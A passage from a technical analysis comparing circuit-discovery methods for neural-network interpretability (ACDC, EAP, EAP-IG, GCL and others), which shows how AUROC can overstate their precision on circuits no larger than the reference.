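| 0.02 | 2 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 13 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 26 | 152 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 52 | 304 |
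| 0.5 | 55 | 131 | 760 |
| 1 | 110 | 262 | 1,520 |

On the smallest graphs, the first three sizes allow no edges. A circuit with 5.7% of the edges would have about 6 edges on these graphs, and the nearest sizes are 5 and 11 edges. On a graph with 262 edges, it would have about 15, between the sizes of 13 and 26.

Suppose two methods each have 5 correct edges among their top 13 and all 15 correct edges among their top 26. In the top 15, the first has 7 correct edges (precision 0.47) and the second has 5 (precision 0.33). Their AUROCs are identical if they also agree at the other sizes used to compute the ROC curve.

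The grid is even coarser at the other end. On the same graph, a reference edge ranked 132nd has the same effect on the area as one ranked last, because both enter between the final two circuits. A method that ranks some reference edges near the bottom can therefore score higher with ten sizes than with every threshold. This may partly explain PGExplainer's fall. The main version also allowed each method's circuits to be built either by taking the top edges or by greedy search, which can change the edges kept.

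Tan and colleagues prefer the ten sizes because they make circuit sizes comparable across methods. Using every threshold gives ACDC and SP at most 16 points from their sweeps, while the other methods can have hundreds. Both versions give little weight to small circuits. At a prevalence of 5.7%, circuits no larger than the reference fill only the leftmost 6% of the plot. Adding thresholds shows this part of the curve in more detail but doesn't increase its weight in the score.

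### Precision at the size of the reference

Tan and colleagues therefore also measured precision and recall for circuits with no more edges than the reference. The table gives the medians of this precision and recall over the 16 cases, along with the median AUROC computed using every threshold. The average precision is computed using the ten sizes and then averaged over the cases.

| Method | AUROC, every threshold | Average precision | Precision, small circuit | Recall, small circuit |
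|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.581 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.615 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.487 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.489 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.553 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| SP on edges | 0.855 | 0.509 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| SP on nodes | 0.848 | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

GCL's small-circuit results come from the network whose AUROC with ten sizes was 0.946, yet nearly half of the edges it returns are wrong and it misses more than half of the reference. These errors are compatible with the high AUROC because, by the bound derived earlier for rankings, an AUROC of 0.946 at a prevalence of 5.7% guarantees a precision of only about 0.05 at the size of the reference.

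ACDC has the highest precision, partly because it returns fewer edges. Its precision is well above its recall, so its circuits are usually smaller than the reference. EAP-IG and EAP recover slightly more of the reference but are less precise. EAP-IG has the best average precision.

EAP does much better in Tan and colleagues' comparison than in Gupta and colleagues'. Its mean AUROC, computed using every threshold, is 0.896, while its median is 0.960, because a few cases with very low scores pull the mean down. Small gradients in some models could cause these low scores. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Tan and colleagues also used a different set of cases and chose between signed and absolute scores separately for each method.

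A control experiment gives another example of how little AUROC can show about small circuits. Tan and colleagues retrained GCL without the connections that let edges exchange information. With ten sizes, the median AUROC fell only from 0.946 to 0.926, but for circuits no larger than the reference, precision fell from 0.534 to 0.381 and recall from 0.462 to 0.300.

GCL trained on circuits from the same family of artificial models, an advantage it wouldn't have on an ordinary language model. It still recovered less of the small circuits than ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, which need no training on known circuits.

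Larger circuits recover more of the reference edges but also include more wrong ones. When EAP-IG could keep 5% of the edges, its median recall was 0.929 and its median precision was 0.477. At 10%, median recall rose to 1.000 but median precision fell to 0.289. In a graph with 262 edges, 10% is about 26 edges, which a researcher could check by hand, whereas 10% of GPT-2 Small's edges would be too many.
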